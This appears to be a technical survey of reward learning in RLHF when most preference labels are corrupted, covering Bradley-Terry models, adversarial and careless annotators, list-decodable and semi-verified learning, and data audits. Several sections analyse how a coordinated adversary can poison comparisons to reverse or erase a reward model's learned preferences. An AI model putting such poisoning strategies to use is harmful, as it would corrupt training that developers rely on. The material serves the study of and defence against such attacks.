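# Reward learning when most preference data is corrupted

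## Preference data, reward models and kinds of corruption

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems towards goals that are easier to recognise than to write down. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's judgements about which outputs are better and use them to fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly. The reward model replaces human judges because people could never judge every output produced in training, but it also reproduces their mistakes. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that the last step can make those mistakes worse, because the language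 model drifts towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

Most work on bad preference data assumes that good judgements outnumber bad ones, but a smaller line of theory drops that assumption. Suppose only a quarter of the judgements reflect the preferences a developer wants to learn, the rest are wrong, careless or hostile, and nobody has marked which are which. The developer can still learn something from this data, though usually not a single reward function.

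### Collecting comparisons

A comparison records a prompt, the answer a judge preferred and the answer the judge rejected. Commonly, an annotator chats with a model, sees two candidate replies and picks one. Many interfaces also let the annotator rate how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale that allows ties or, in some early work, an eight-point scale that doesn't. Developers then usually reduce the rating to a simple choice between the two replies. They often hire annotators through data vendors. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Some chat products collect choices from ordinary users, and teams that cannot afford human data often use another language model as the judge.

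The preferred answer is not necessarily good. An annotator who sees two wrong answers still picks the better one, and the record does not show that both were wrong.

### Fitting the reward model

To turn choices into scores, developers most often use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is the first strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, gives

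P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 1/2, and a wide gap gives a near-certain choice. Fitting means choosing the r that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is to say the r that maximises the log-likelihood

L(r) = Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

with one term per comparison. Only gaps between rewards enter the formula. The zero level of reward is therefore arbitrary, separately for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

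Most of the theory concerns the linear case, r(x) = w·x, where x is a list of d numbers that describe an output (its features), w is a list of d weights, and d is the dimension of the problem. The gap r(a) − r(b) becomes w·(a − b), and fitting becomes ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The linear case is relevant to practice because, according to Lambert, the most common reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the network's last internal representation into one score. If a developer froze everything below that layer, the linear theory would apply directly. But developers normally train the rest of the network too, so the theory is much less useful for the models they build.

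Suppose, for example, that the two features are correctness and needless length, and that honest judges weight them by w = (2, −1). Answer a has features (1, 0.5) and reward 1.5. Answer b has features (0.5, 1) and reward 0. An honest judge prefers a to b with probability σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

During fitting, each comparison pushes w along the feature difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. The size of the push is the probability the current model gives the opposite choice. At the true weights, a label preferring a pushes with size 0.18, and a label preferring b pushes the other way with size 0.82. Honest judges pick a 82% of the time and b 18% of the time, so the pushes cancel and the fit settles at the true weights. Corrupted labels upset this balance by an amount that depends on their pattern at least as much as on their number.

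### The honest fraction

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes corruption with one number, the honest fraction α. Out of n data points, αn are independent draws from the distribution of interest, and the learner assumes nothing about the other (1 − α)n. Depending on the setting, α is the fraction of honest comparisons, annotators, or batches (groups of data points that share a known source). All worked examples from here on use α = 0.25, so out of 10,000 comparisons, 2,500 are honest and 7,500 could be anything.

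Honest annotators also make mistakes. Two honest judges of the pair above agree only 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). Real annotators agree at similar rates. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement among its human annotators on 300 samples and gives a range of 60% to 75% for comparison. Disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence of corruption. The share of wrong labels is also not 1 − α, since an annotator who chooses at random picks the better answer half the time.

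### Kinds of corruption

In the mildest case, each label flips at random with a fixed probability, regardless of content. If that probability is below one half, the better answer still wins more often than it loses. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) cites two classic results that show how much the kind of corruption matters. Under random label flips, learning is possible at any rate below one half. Under malicious noise, where a share ρ of the examples can be anything, a learner that aims for error ε needs ρ < ε/(1 + ε). A learner that aims for 5% error can therefore tolerate less than 4.8% bad examples.

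Careless annotators answer without reading, or without having a view. If they guess independently, the effect is the same as flipping labels at random, so having three quarters of annotators guess is equivalent to flipping 37.5% of honest labels. In the worked pair, the share of labels for a falls from 82% to 58%, and the fitted gap in reward shrinks from 1.5 to 0.32. Answer a still wins, but its lead over an even split falls to a quarter of its original size, so a developer needs roughly sixteen times as many labels to detect it.

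*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) reports a real case of errors averaging out, though in a labelling task with right answers rather than in preference data. Annotators decided whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or singular. Crowdworkers were right about 69% of the time and a small group of students 81%, but a majority vote among 48 annotators from both groups was right 86.2% of the time.

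Collecting more votes does not correct annotators' errors if those errors lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They found that the inconsistency in two preference datasets leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

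Annotators can make the same errors whether or not they plan to. In Hartmann's study, many participants seem to have treated "everyone" and "no one" as generic, although the instructions listed both as plural. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that annotation conditions shift many raters in the same direction. Annotators may also have a motive to coordinate deliberately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites work showing that Bradley-Terry reward learning can give people reasons to misreport when groups want different things. If the dishonest three quarters of annotators all pick b in the worked pair, the share of labels for a falls to 20% and the fitted gap becomes −1.36. The reward model then ranks the two answers in the wrong order, with a gap almost as large as the correct one from clean data.

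An adversary who controls labels can do more by choosing each false label based on the rest of the data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding an arbitrary term δ to the Bradley-Terry formula for each comparison, P = σ(r(a) − r(b) + δ). For the worked pair, δ = −3 turns an 82% preference for a into an 18% one. The method estimates the rewards and the δ terms together, with a penalty that keeps most of the δ terms at zero. Its proof requires the share of corrupted labels to approach zero as the dataset grows. The error bound contains a term proportional to that share, so if the share stays at three quarters, more data does not shrink that term.

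Some adversaries also supply the items, writing their own prompts and answers. In the linear model, a comparison's influence on the fit grows with the length of a − b, so one planted pair with a feature difference a thousand times the usual size can outweigh a thousand uncorrupted pairs. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger for classifiers built from polynomials, where a single bad point that is far enough out can make even a good solution look arbitrarily poor. But items that extreme are easy to spot, and filtering methods rely on that.

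### Adding to clean data and replacing it

Klivans and colleagues also define two ways a dataset can be contaminated. Under *bounded contamination*, an adversary sees a clean sample and replaces a share η of its points. Under *heavy contamination*, the adversary keeps all the clean points and adds new ones, making the dataset up to Q times its original size. An honest fraction of 0.25 corresponds to Q = 4.

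When most labels are corrupted, it matters a lot whether the adversary can replace honest labels or only add false ones. Suppose 10,000 honest judges compare a and b, and about 1,820 of them (18%) prefer b. An adversary who can replace 7,500 labels can choose to discard only labels that favour a. Of the 2,500 genuine labels left, 73% favour b, the reverse of the honest majority's preference. An adversary who can only add labels cannot choose which honest ones remain, so 2,500 honest labels would still be a fair sample however many false ones were added.

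Klivans and colleagues don't let the adversary remove data in their definition of heavy contamination, because that would turn the task into learning from truncated data, which is a separate problem. When the adversary replaces data, their guarantee allows an error of about 2η. At η = 1/4, that is 50%, no better than guessing between two labels. Charikar and colleagues' setting, in which a fraction of the data is honest, counts as adding data because the honest points must be independent draws.

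### When a corrupted majority is realistic

Public preference datasets, taken whole, do not seem to be mostly corrupted. Pan and colleagues ran a tool that flags suspect labels on five of them, and the estimates ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%. These estimates are uncertain. For HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, the tool flagged 39%. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), an AI arbiter judged 18.4% of randomly chosen test pairs from the same dataset to be mislabelled, but when two more AI models repeated the arbitration, all three agreed on only 48% of pairs. Still, the figures suggest that a corrupted majority is more likely in part of a dataset, or in data from an unusual source, than in a large general collection.

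One such part consists of questions that most annotators get wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery among the things that sway judges. When annotators compare a fluent wrong answer with a halting correct one on a hard technical question, those who can tell which is right may well be a minority. The dataset-wide error rate hides this because most of the questions are easy.

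A whole pool of annotators can also be corrupted. This is a clear risk when labels come from open sign-up or from users of a public product, because one party can run many accounts. Automated labelling carries a similar risk without any malice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used several language models to label comparisons, under much the same guidelines as the human annotators. If a team uses only one model, all of its automated labels effectively come from a single annotator, and that model's errors recur in every comparison of the same kind. Pan and colleagues warn, for example, that AI judges tend to favour long answers with factual errors.

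In the most ordinary kind of corruption, nobody makes an error. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) describes a hypothetical market research dataset in which each customer has rated two or three products from a long catalogue. Someone later wants to know what full-time students like, but the dataset does not record who was a student. If a quarter of the customers were students, the honest fraction is 0.25. The other customers answered sincerely and carefully, but their answers count as corruption for this purpose because they reflect other people's tastes. Meister and Valiant propose hiring a few students to rate a small random selection of products, and they prove that these ratings can be used to recover the students' preferences across the catalogue if each customer has rated enough items. They suggest the same approach for studying carriers of a genetic mutation that medical records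 do not mention.

### Two relaxed goals

When the honest fraction α is one half or less, no method can guarantee a single correct answer, because the rest of the data may imitate honest data with different preferences. At α = 0.25, the data can contain four equally convincing groups. Researchers have responded by accepting weaker guarantees or using a small amount of outside information.

A weaker goal is to return a short list of answers instead of a single one. Charikar and colleagues call a problem *(m, ε) list-decodably solvable* if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, at least one of which is accurate to within error ε. For a linear reward model, the answers are weight vectors w₁, …, w_m, and at least one must lie within ε of the honest w. A good list has about 1/α entries, or at worst a number polynomial in 1/α. Without a limit on length, the goal would be trivial, since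 a long enough list of guesses always contains a good one.

The idea comes from coding theory. In the late 1950s Elias and Wozencraft proposed that the receiver of a badly garbled message should list every message that could have produced it. In 2008 Balcan, Blum and Vempala, in *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions*, applied the idea to clustering, the task of sorting items into groups. Their data was ambiguous, not corrupted. Given documents on baseball, football, theoretical computer science and AI, and a request for three groups, an algorithm has no way to determine whether to merge the two sports or the two computer science topics. They let it return a few clusterings, at least one of them nearly right, for an expert to choose from. Charikar and colleagues then applied the idea to data of which only a minority is uncorrupted.

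Charikar and colleagues introduced the *semi-verified* model, in which the learner gets outside help from a small trusted set. The learner sees the same n untrusted points plus k verified points, which are known to come from the distribution of interest, with k far smaller than n. The name resembles "semi-supervised learning", which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Meister and Valiant's hired students are one such trusted set.

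A method for either goal can be used to achieve the other, but one direction is much less efficient. Given a list of m candidates, a learner should need only on the order of log m verified points to find a good one. Given a method that works with k verified points, a learner can produce a list by repeatedly drawing k random points from the untrusted data and running the method as if they were verified. Each draw contains only uncorrupted points with probability about α^k, so the list needs on the order of (1/α)^k entries, which is 1,024 when α = 0.25 and k = 5.

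## Why one answer cannot be recovered from a corrupted majority

A short proof shows that no method can guarantee a single correct answer when α ≤ 1/2, however much data the learner collects. How much the learner can still recover depends on whether annotators gave numerical scores or only picked a winner, and on how freely an adversary could choose the corrupted answers.

### Two worlds with the same data

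Write P₁ for the distribution of honest data when the true weights are w₁, and P₂ for the distribution when they are w₂. Let w₁ and w₂ be more than 2ε apart, so that no single answer lies within ε of both. In the first world, the honest data follows P₁, and an adversary fills another share α of the dataset with imitations drawn from P₂. In the second world, the honest data follows P₂ and the imitations come from P₁. In both worlds the adversary fills the remaining space from the same distribution R. Either way, the learner sees samples from

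D = αP₁ + αP₂ + (1 − 2α)R.

The construction works as long as the filler's share, 1 − 2α, is not negative, which means α ≤ 1/2.

Because the data has the same distribution in both worlds, the learner returns the same answers with the same probabilities. Its chances of success in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it fails half the time or more. More data only makes its estimate of D more precise. At α = 0.25 there can be four equally convincing groups, and the learner then succeeds at most a quarter of the time in the worst case, no better than picking a group at random.

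An honest majority only partly removes this ambiguity. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) gives a general rule based on total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a fraction α of the data is honest, arbitrary corruption can hide the difference between any two distributions whose distance is at most (1 − α)/α. With 80% honest data, this limit is 0.25. At α = 1/2 it reaches 1, the largest possible distance, so corruption can hide the difference between any two distributions.

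### The breakdown point

Robust statistics has an older result with the same threshold, but it applies only to some estimators. It concerns the breakdown point, which Hampel introduced in 1968. In the finite-sample version, an estimator's breakdown point on n points is k/n, where k is the smallest number of points someone must alter to move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. Altering one point is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, while the median's is about 1/2.

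An estimator of a central value is *translation equivariant* if adding c to every data point adds c to the estimate. For n data points, the breakdown point of any such estimator is at most ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, traces this bound to work by Donoho in 1982 and notes that it is sharp.

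The proof is another two-worlds argument. Starting from 10,000 numbers, an adversary can either raise the last 5,000 by c or lower the first 5,000 by c. The second dataset is the first with every number lowered by c, so by equivariance their estimates differ by exactly c. At least one of them must therefore differ from the estimate on the original data by c/2 or more, and the adversary can make c as large as it likes.

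*Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) extends the bound to other problems. In linear regression, equivariance means that adding x·a to each score adds a to the estimated weights. The bound becomes ⌊(n − nΔ + 1)/2⌋/n, where Δ is the largest share of data points that such a shift can leave unchanged. If some feature is zero in 60% of the data, Δ is at least 0.6 and the bound falls to about 20% or lower.

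Without equivariance, the limit no longer applies. An estimator that always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1. Davies and Gather construct a more sensible estimator with the same breakdown point, which runs least squares and clips the result to between −n and n. It still converges to the truth on clean data. They also show that the limit does not apply to logistic regression, which includes the Bradley-Terry model, because swapping all the yes/no labels reverses the sign of the weights, but no such transformation sends them towards infinity. With a small penalty on large rewards, Davies and Gather get a breakdown point of 1 − k/n for k features, which is 0.999 with ten features and 10,000 data points.

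A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite, which is not very reassuring for preference data. In the worked pair, a coordinated majority produced a fitted gap of −1.36, which ranks the answers in the wrong order but does not count as a breakdown because it is finite. The two-worlds argument limits the accuracy of every method, equivariant or not.

### Erasing single comparisons

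The two-worlds argument still allows a short list with one entry for each group. But if each record is a single choice between two answers, and nobody knows which records came from the same annotator, an adversary can make a short list impossible too.

Let honest judges always pick the better answer, with α = 0.25. If the other 75% of answers are wrong two times in three, the share of right answers on every pair is

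0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5.

Every label is now a fair coin toss whatever the true reward function is, so the labels contain no information about it. Meister and Valiant make the same observation about reviews of individual items. For any other α ≤ 1/2, an adversary can produce the same effect by making the corrupted answers right with probability (1/2 − α)/(1 − α).

This can happen without an adversary. If a third of the corrupted annotators sincerely held exactly the opposite preferences and the rest guessed carelessly, the corrupted annotators' answers would be wrong two times in three. A pool that is one quarter honest annotators, one quarter annotators with opposite preferences and one half guessers therefore produces labels that carry no information about the honest annotators' preferences.

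The labels look the same whatever the true reward function is, so an algorithm's list of candidates cannot depend on it. To be sure of including a good candidate, the list needs one near every possible reward function. Suppose weight vectors have length 1, since rescaling them does not change any ranking, and a candidate is good if it points within 30 degrees of the true direction. With d features, each candidate covers at most a fraction 2^(−d) of all directions, so the list needs at least 2^d entries. That is more than a million for 20 features and about 10^30 for 100.

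Labels that split evenly on every pair would make a developer suspicious, but an adversary can also make the data look normal. At α = 0.25, whatever the honest judges answer, the other 75% can bring the overall share of votes for an answer to any value from 25% to 75%. They can therefore make the data match the choices of Bradley-Terry judges who have an entirely different reward function, provided the rewards of any two compared answers differ by at most ln 3, or about 1.1. A reward model trained on this data would fit it well but be unrelated to the honest judges' preferences.

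In the worst case, a semi-verified learner whose comparisons are not grouped by annotator needs as many trusted comparisons as a learner with no other data. Knowing which answers came from the same annotator lowers the threshold, because a sequence of answers is harder to cancel than a single one.

Missing annotator information is a problem even when every annotator is sincere. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, a learner cannot in general recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Suppose three quarters of users prefer a to b with a reward gap of 1, and one quarter prefer b with a gap of 5. About 55% of labels favour a, although b has the higher average reward. If all users preferred a with a gap of 0.2, the labels would split the same way, but a would have the higher average reward.

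### Honest mistakes raise the barrier

If honest judges err with probability p, their right answers make up only α(1 − p) of the data. An adversary can bring the overall accuracy down to one half whenever α(1 − p) ≤ 1/2, or equivalently

α ≤ 1/(2 − 2p).

At p = 0.25 this limit is 2/3. Two thirds of the answers are then honest and 75% accurate, and the remaining third are always wrong. Corrupting only a third of the answers is therefore enough to make the data uninformative, because half of all answers are right and half are wrong.

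Judges with this error rate agree with each other 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), which is within the 60% to 75% range that *TaP* gives for human annotators. If errors are independent and equally common on every pair, the limit falls from 0.69 to 0.59 as agreement rises across that range. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors are more common on close pairs, so the honest preference on those pairs is easier to erase. For the worked pair, where honest judges choose the better answer 82% of the time, the limit is 0.61. A developer guarding against the worst case therefore needs considerably more than a bare honest majority.

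### Why numerical scores are harder to erase

Comparisons are easy to erase because two unrelated reward functions rank a random pair the same way about half the time. Every candidate function therefore matches about half the labels in an erased dataset, well above the quarter that are uncorrupted.

Now suppose annotators report a number, y = w·x plus a small error. Two candidates w and w′ predict nearly the same score for an output only if x·(w − w′) is close to zero, which is rare when the features follow a normal distribution and the candidates are far apart. A rival reward function can no longer fit many of the honest points by chance, so an adversary has to use corrupted data to support each rival.

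*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) uses this to limit the number of rivals. It considers only candidates that fit nearly all of some subset containing a share α/2 of the data, and it requires that distant rivals fit very little of the same subset. Candidates count as distant if they are further apart than about σ/α, up to a logarithmic factor, where σ is the size of the honest scoring error. Subsets belonging to distant candidates therefore hardly overlap. Since they must all fit inside one dataset, there are fewer than 4/α such candidates, or 16 at α = 0.25. The resulting procedure needs on the order of d/α³ scores and an impractical amount of computing, but it shows that a short list exists. A single accurate answer still cannot be recovered, because the two-worlds argument also applies to scores.

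Scores lose this advantage when the features are too coarse. Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) proved in *List-Decodable Linear Regression* that if each of d features is 0 or 1 at random, no list shorter than d is enough. The erasure argument applies because if the true reward equals one of the features, honest scores are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Corrupted scores can then cancel the honest ones just as corrupted labels do, and all d features remain equally plausible as the true reward. Checklist items, such as whether an answer cites a source, are features of this kind.

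### Labels that flip at random

So far the adversary has been free to choose the most damaging corruption. Independent random flips leave something to learn even when they hit most of the labels. If each label flips with probability p, and an honest judge prefers a to b with probability s, the recorded label favours a with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2p)(s − 1/2).

Flipping labels with probability p multiplies the judge's lean away from an even split by 1 − 2p. At p = 0.75, that factor is −0.5. In the worked pair, the share of labels for a falls from 82% to 34%, and the fitted gap goes from 1.5 to −0.66. Every pair is reversed in the same way, so with enough data the reward model learns the reverse of the true ordering. This does much less lasting damage than flipping half the labels, because a reversed ordering can be reversed back, while at p = 0.5 the factor is 0 and the labels carry no information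 about the ordering.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives the same factor for models that learn from automatically tested responses. If all the test results in a group are flipped together with probability p, the expected training signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so it keeps its direction when p is below one half. The paper limits this conclusion to its own corruption rule. Some responses also carried penalties that the flips did not affect, so some reward information remained even at a 50% flip rate.

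A developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether to reverse the learned ordering, because a reward function r with flip rate p gives exactly the same label probabilities as −r with flip rate 1 − p. This ambiguity also affects methods that try to correct flips during training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss with a separate flip probability for each comparison. At an estimated probability of 0.5, the comparison gets no weight, and above 0.5, the training step changes direction if the model is uncertain about the pair. Without something beyond the labels to determine the direction, such as an assumption that most labels are right, these estimates could settle on the reversed solution.

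A few trusted comparisons can provide that anchor. Take k of them, each with a 75% chance of matching the true ordering, and keep whichever of r and −r agrees with more of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of a wrong choice to

exp(−2k × 0.25²) = exp(−k/8).

This falls below 1% at k = 37, and an exact binomial calculation lowers the required k to 19. Neither number depends on the dimension or the size of the untrusted dataset, as long as that dataset was large enough to learn the ordering up to its sign.

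One bit is enough only because the flip rate is the same for every question. If annotators are mostly right about easy questions and mostly wrong about hard ones, the developer needs to check the two kinds separately.

### Outliers chosen without sight of the data

Another restriction lets an adversary make the errors as large as it likes, but it must choose them before seeing the items. Statisticians call this *oblivious* corruption. In linear regression, the scores are y = w·x + η, where η is the error and a share α of the errors are small. The two-worlds argument no longer works, because disguising data from w₁ as data from w₂ requires an error of x·(w₂ − w₁), which depends on the item x.

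d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, proved that a learner can then recover a single accurate answer even as the corrupted share approaches 100%, provided the dataset grows fast enough. With one feature, the reason is easy to see. Dividing a score by its feature value gives y/x = w + η/x. If x is equally likely to be positive or negative and has no connection with η, the corrupted ratios fall above and below w equally often. The honest ratios gather around w, so the median ends up there too. For many features, d'Orsi and colleagues take such a median for each one, subtract the resulting predictions from the scores and repeat with fresh data. The computing time is proportional to nd, about the same as reading the dataset once.

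The main guarantee is for the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small errors but only linearly for large ones, and so limits the influence of any single outlier. With normally distributed features and n at least a constant times d/α², the squared error of the estimated weights is at most on the order of d/(α²n). At α = 0.25, α²n is n/16, so, ignoring constants, 10,000 scores give about the same accuracy as 625 clean ones. That is a large loss, but the dataset is still usable.

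The result also holds for many other feature distributions, as long as the information about each direction is spread over enough data points. If a feature appears in only a few outputs, all of their scores might be corrupted, and then no method could learn the feature's weight.

If the honest scores contain no error, about d/α scores are enough in principle, or 4d at α = 0.25. The best known efficient algorithms need about d/α², or 16d. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, give evidence that much of this gap is unavoidable. They study statistical query algorithms, which use data only through estimated averages and include most known learning methods. In their hard case, the errors take evenly spaced values, including zero. These errors have almost the same averages as bell-curve noise,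 which hides the exactly correct scores. An efficient algorithm of this type needs the equivalent of at least √d/α² samples, up to logarithmic factors. They conjecture that the true requirement is d/α².

When scores pass through a non-linear function g, such as a sigmoid, it is not always possible to identify a single answer. *Distribution-Independent Regression for Generalized Linear Models with Oblivious Corruptions* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2023) establishes when it is possible, without assuming a particular feature distribution. Identification fails when an inaccurate candidate's outputs nearly equal the true outputs plus a constant, because the corrupted errors can account for the constant. The paper's algorithm then returns a list of candidates, each close to the true function plus some constant. This is a mild problem for reward learning, where only differences between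 rewards matter.

These theorems concern numerical scores, but the idea carries over to comparisons. The equivalent of an oblivious outlier is an annotator whose choice doesn't depend on the content of the answers, such as someone who always clicks the first one. If 75% of annotators do that in the worked pair, answer a wins 95% of the time when the interface shows it first and 20% when it comes second. Randomising the order gives an average of 58%, the same as if those annotators had guessed. Scripted accounts that never read the answers are oblivious in this sense, but annotators who share a liking for long or flattering answers are not, because their errors depend on what they read.

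## Measuring the corruption and deciding whether ordinary robust methods suffice

Before choosing a method, a developer needs to know how much of the data is wrong and in what way. The direct way to find out is an audit, in which people the developer trusts to judge well relabel a random sample and the developer counts how often their labels match the recorded ones. Often, plain fitting or a method built for data with a corrupted minority of labels will turn out to be good enough.

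### Re-labelling a random sample

The developer draws random pairs from the whole dataset, hides the recorded labels, shuffles the order of the two answers and asks the trusted judges to choose. The judges should also have a "both are bad" option. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-annotated part of HH-RLHF and found pairs in which both answers were harmful or wrong. The original annotators had no such option and had to pick one, so their choices on these pairs mean little.

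With 400 re-labelled pairs, the 95% margin on the agreement rate is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or about 5 percentage points either way. The size of the full dataset barely affects this margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many re-labelled pairs.

Agreement is not the same as accuracy, because trusted judges make mistakes too. Suppose the recorded labels are right with probability p, a trusted judge is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

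A = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

To find q, the developer gives some of the pairs to two trusted judges, who should agree with each other with probability 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)². In the worked pair, honest judges agree 70% of the time, so q ≈ 0.82. If the trusted judges agree with the recorded labels on 55% of pairs, p is about 0.58, the accuracy expected if three quarters of annotators guess. But correcting for q also widens the margin of error from 5 points to about 8, so with a sample of 400 the developer can barely distinguish these labels from coin tosses. A sample of 1,600 reduces the margin to 4 points.

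The developer should then break the errors down by topic and by annotator, which usually requires a larger sample than estimating the overall error rate. A topic that makes up 5% of the data contributes about 20 of 400 pairs, which gives a margin of error of 22 percentage points, so it is worth drawing extra pairs from suspect topics. The number of pairs needed per annotator depends on how noisy honest judgements are. If honest people always agreed, eight pairs would be enough, since a guesser would have only a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight. If trusted judges agree with honest annotators 70% of the time and with guessers 50% of the time, it takes about 70 pairs per annotator to tell them apart with a 5% chance of misclassifying either kind.

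None of this is possible unless the dataset records who gave each label. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major public preference datasets either have a single annotator per item or keep only a consensus label. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) could not compare groups of annotators using HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers, because its scores were averaged and came without annotator identities. Jha recommends that dataset builders keep every annotator's labels.

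### Unreliable annotators and wrong labels

A dataset can come mostly from unreliable annotators and still contain mostly correct labels. If 25% of annotators always pick the better answer and the rest guess, the share of correct labels is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

The better answer still wins more often than it loses, so plain fitting ranks the answers correctly given enough data. For the worked pair, we estimated earlier that this takes roughly sixteen times as many labels, which may be expensive to collect but requires no new theory.

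The same 62.5% can also come from a dataset where 37.5% of annotators always choose the worse answer, or one where annotators do well on most topics and badly on a few. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't determine the honest fraction α, but if honest judges are always right, α can't exceed the share of correct labels.

Plain fitting is most dangerous when errors are concentrated in one topic. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, with 70% of labels correct, and 10% are hard, with 20% correct. Overall accuracy is 65%, slightly better than in the guessing example, but a reward model flexible enough to treat the two kinds separately will learn to rank answers to the hard questions in the wrong order. A 400-pair sample contains about 40 hard questions, about eight of them labeled correctly. That 20% accuracy is clearly below half, even with a margin of error of 12 points, but the developer will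 see it only by tabulating hard questions separately.

Conflicting labels can harm large reward models even when most of the labels are correct. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn spurious features such as text format. The linear theory doesn't predict this, so a developer relying on plain fitting should also check the finished reward model against the trusted labels.

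### What an audit misses

An audit measures agreement with the trusted judges, so it can't detect errors that they share with the annotators. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking et al. (2023) varied how assertive answers sounded and found that this skewed how many factual errors people noticed. If the trusted judges have the same weakness, they will confirm wrong labels and the measured accuracy will be too high.

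Repeating questions to the same annotator exposes random answers. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developer meant something else by the word.

Sampling can also fail to detect corruption concentrated in a small part of the data. If every label on a topic that makes up 1% of the data is wrong, a sample of 400 contains about four of them. These change the estimated corruption rate by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

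Errors that annotators share also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. By the standard formula for correlated observations, even a correlation of 0.05 between annotators means that 100 labels on the same question carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that checks based on agreement would not remove a bias that came from shared working conditions.

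Language models are cheaper than trusted people, but they have their own biases. Jha tested three AI judges on pairs that both experts and crowdworkers had rated, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. They also reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the answers. AI judges can also agree with one another because they share the same mistakes. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes re-annotating 2,400 answers with three additional models, which preserved the direction of 91.7% of preferences and reversed only 1.2%. This shows that the labels depended little on which model gave them, but not that they were correct.

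Stable rankings are not evidence of good labels either. In Jha's data, expert and crowd labels produced the same ranking of six language models, although the two groups often disagreed about individual pairs. Jha estimates that with twenty models, switching groups would almost certainly change the ranking. Errors that cancel out in a ranking can still affect a reward model, because it learns from the individual pairs.

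### Disagreement and error rates in real datasets

The closest published equivalent of an audit is Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers rated every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed and the two crowdworkers agreed, the groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. These are the easier pairs, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate verdict. A developer who used one such expert as the trusted judge would therefore mistake a lot of ordinary disagreement for error.

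Much of this disagreement comes from taste or from vague questions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) found clear splits between annotators on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In samples of these pairs, length was a factor in 38% and 44% respectively, and an unclear prompt in about a fifth. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have overlooked, played a part in 14% and 24%. Yeh and colleagues report a similar pattern for HH-RLHF. Among pairs with low agreement, they attribute 37% of the disagreement to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. A developer who wants to learn one group's preferences has to count the others' sincere answers as corruption, even though those answers aren't mistakes.

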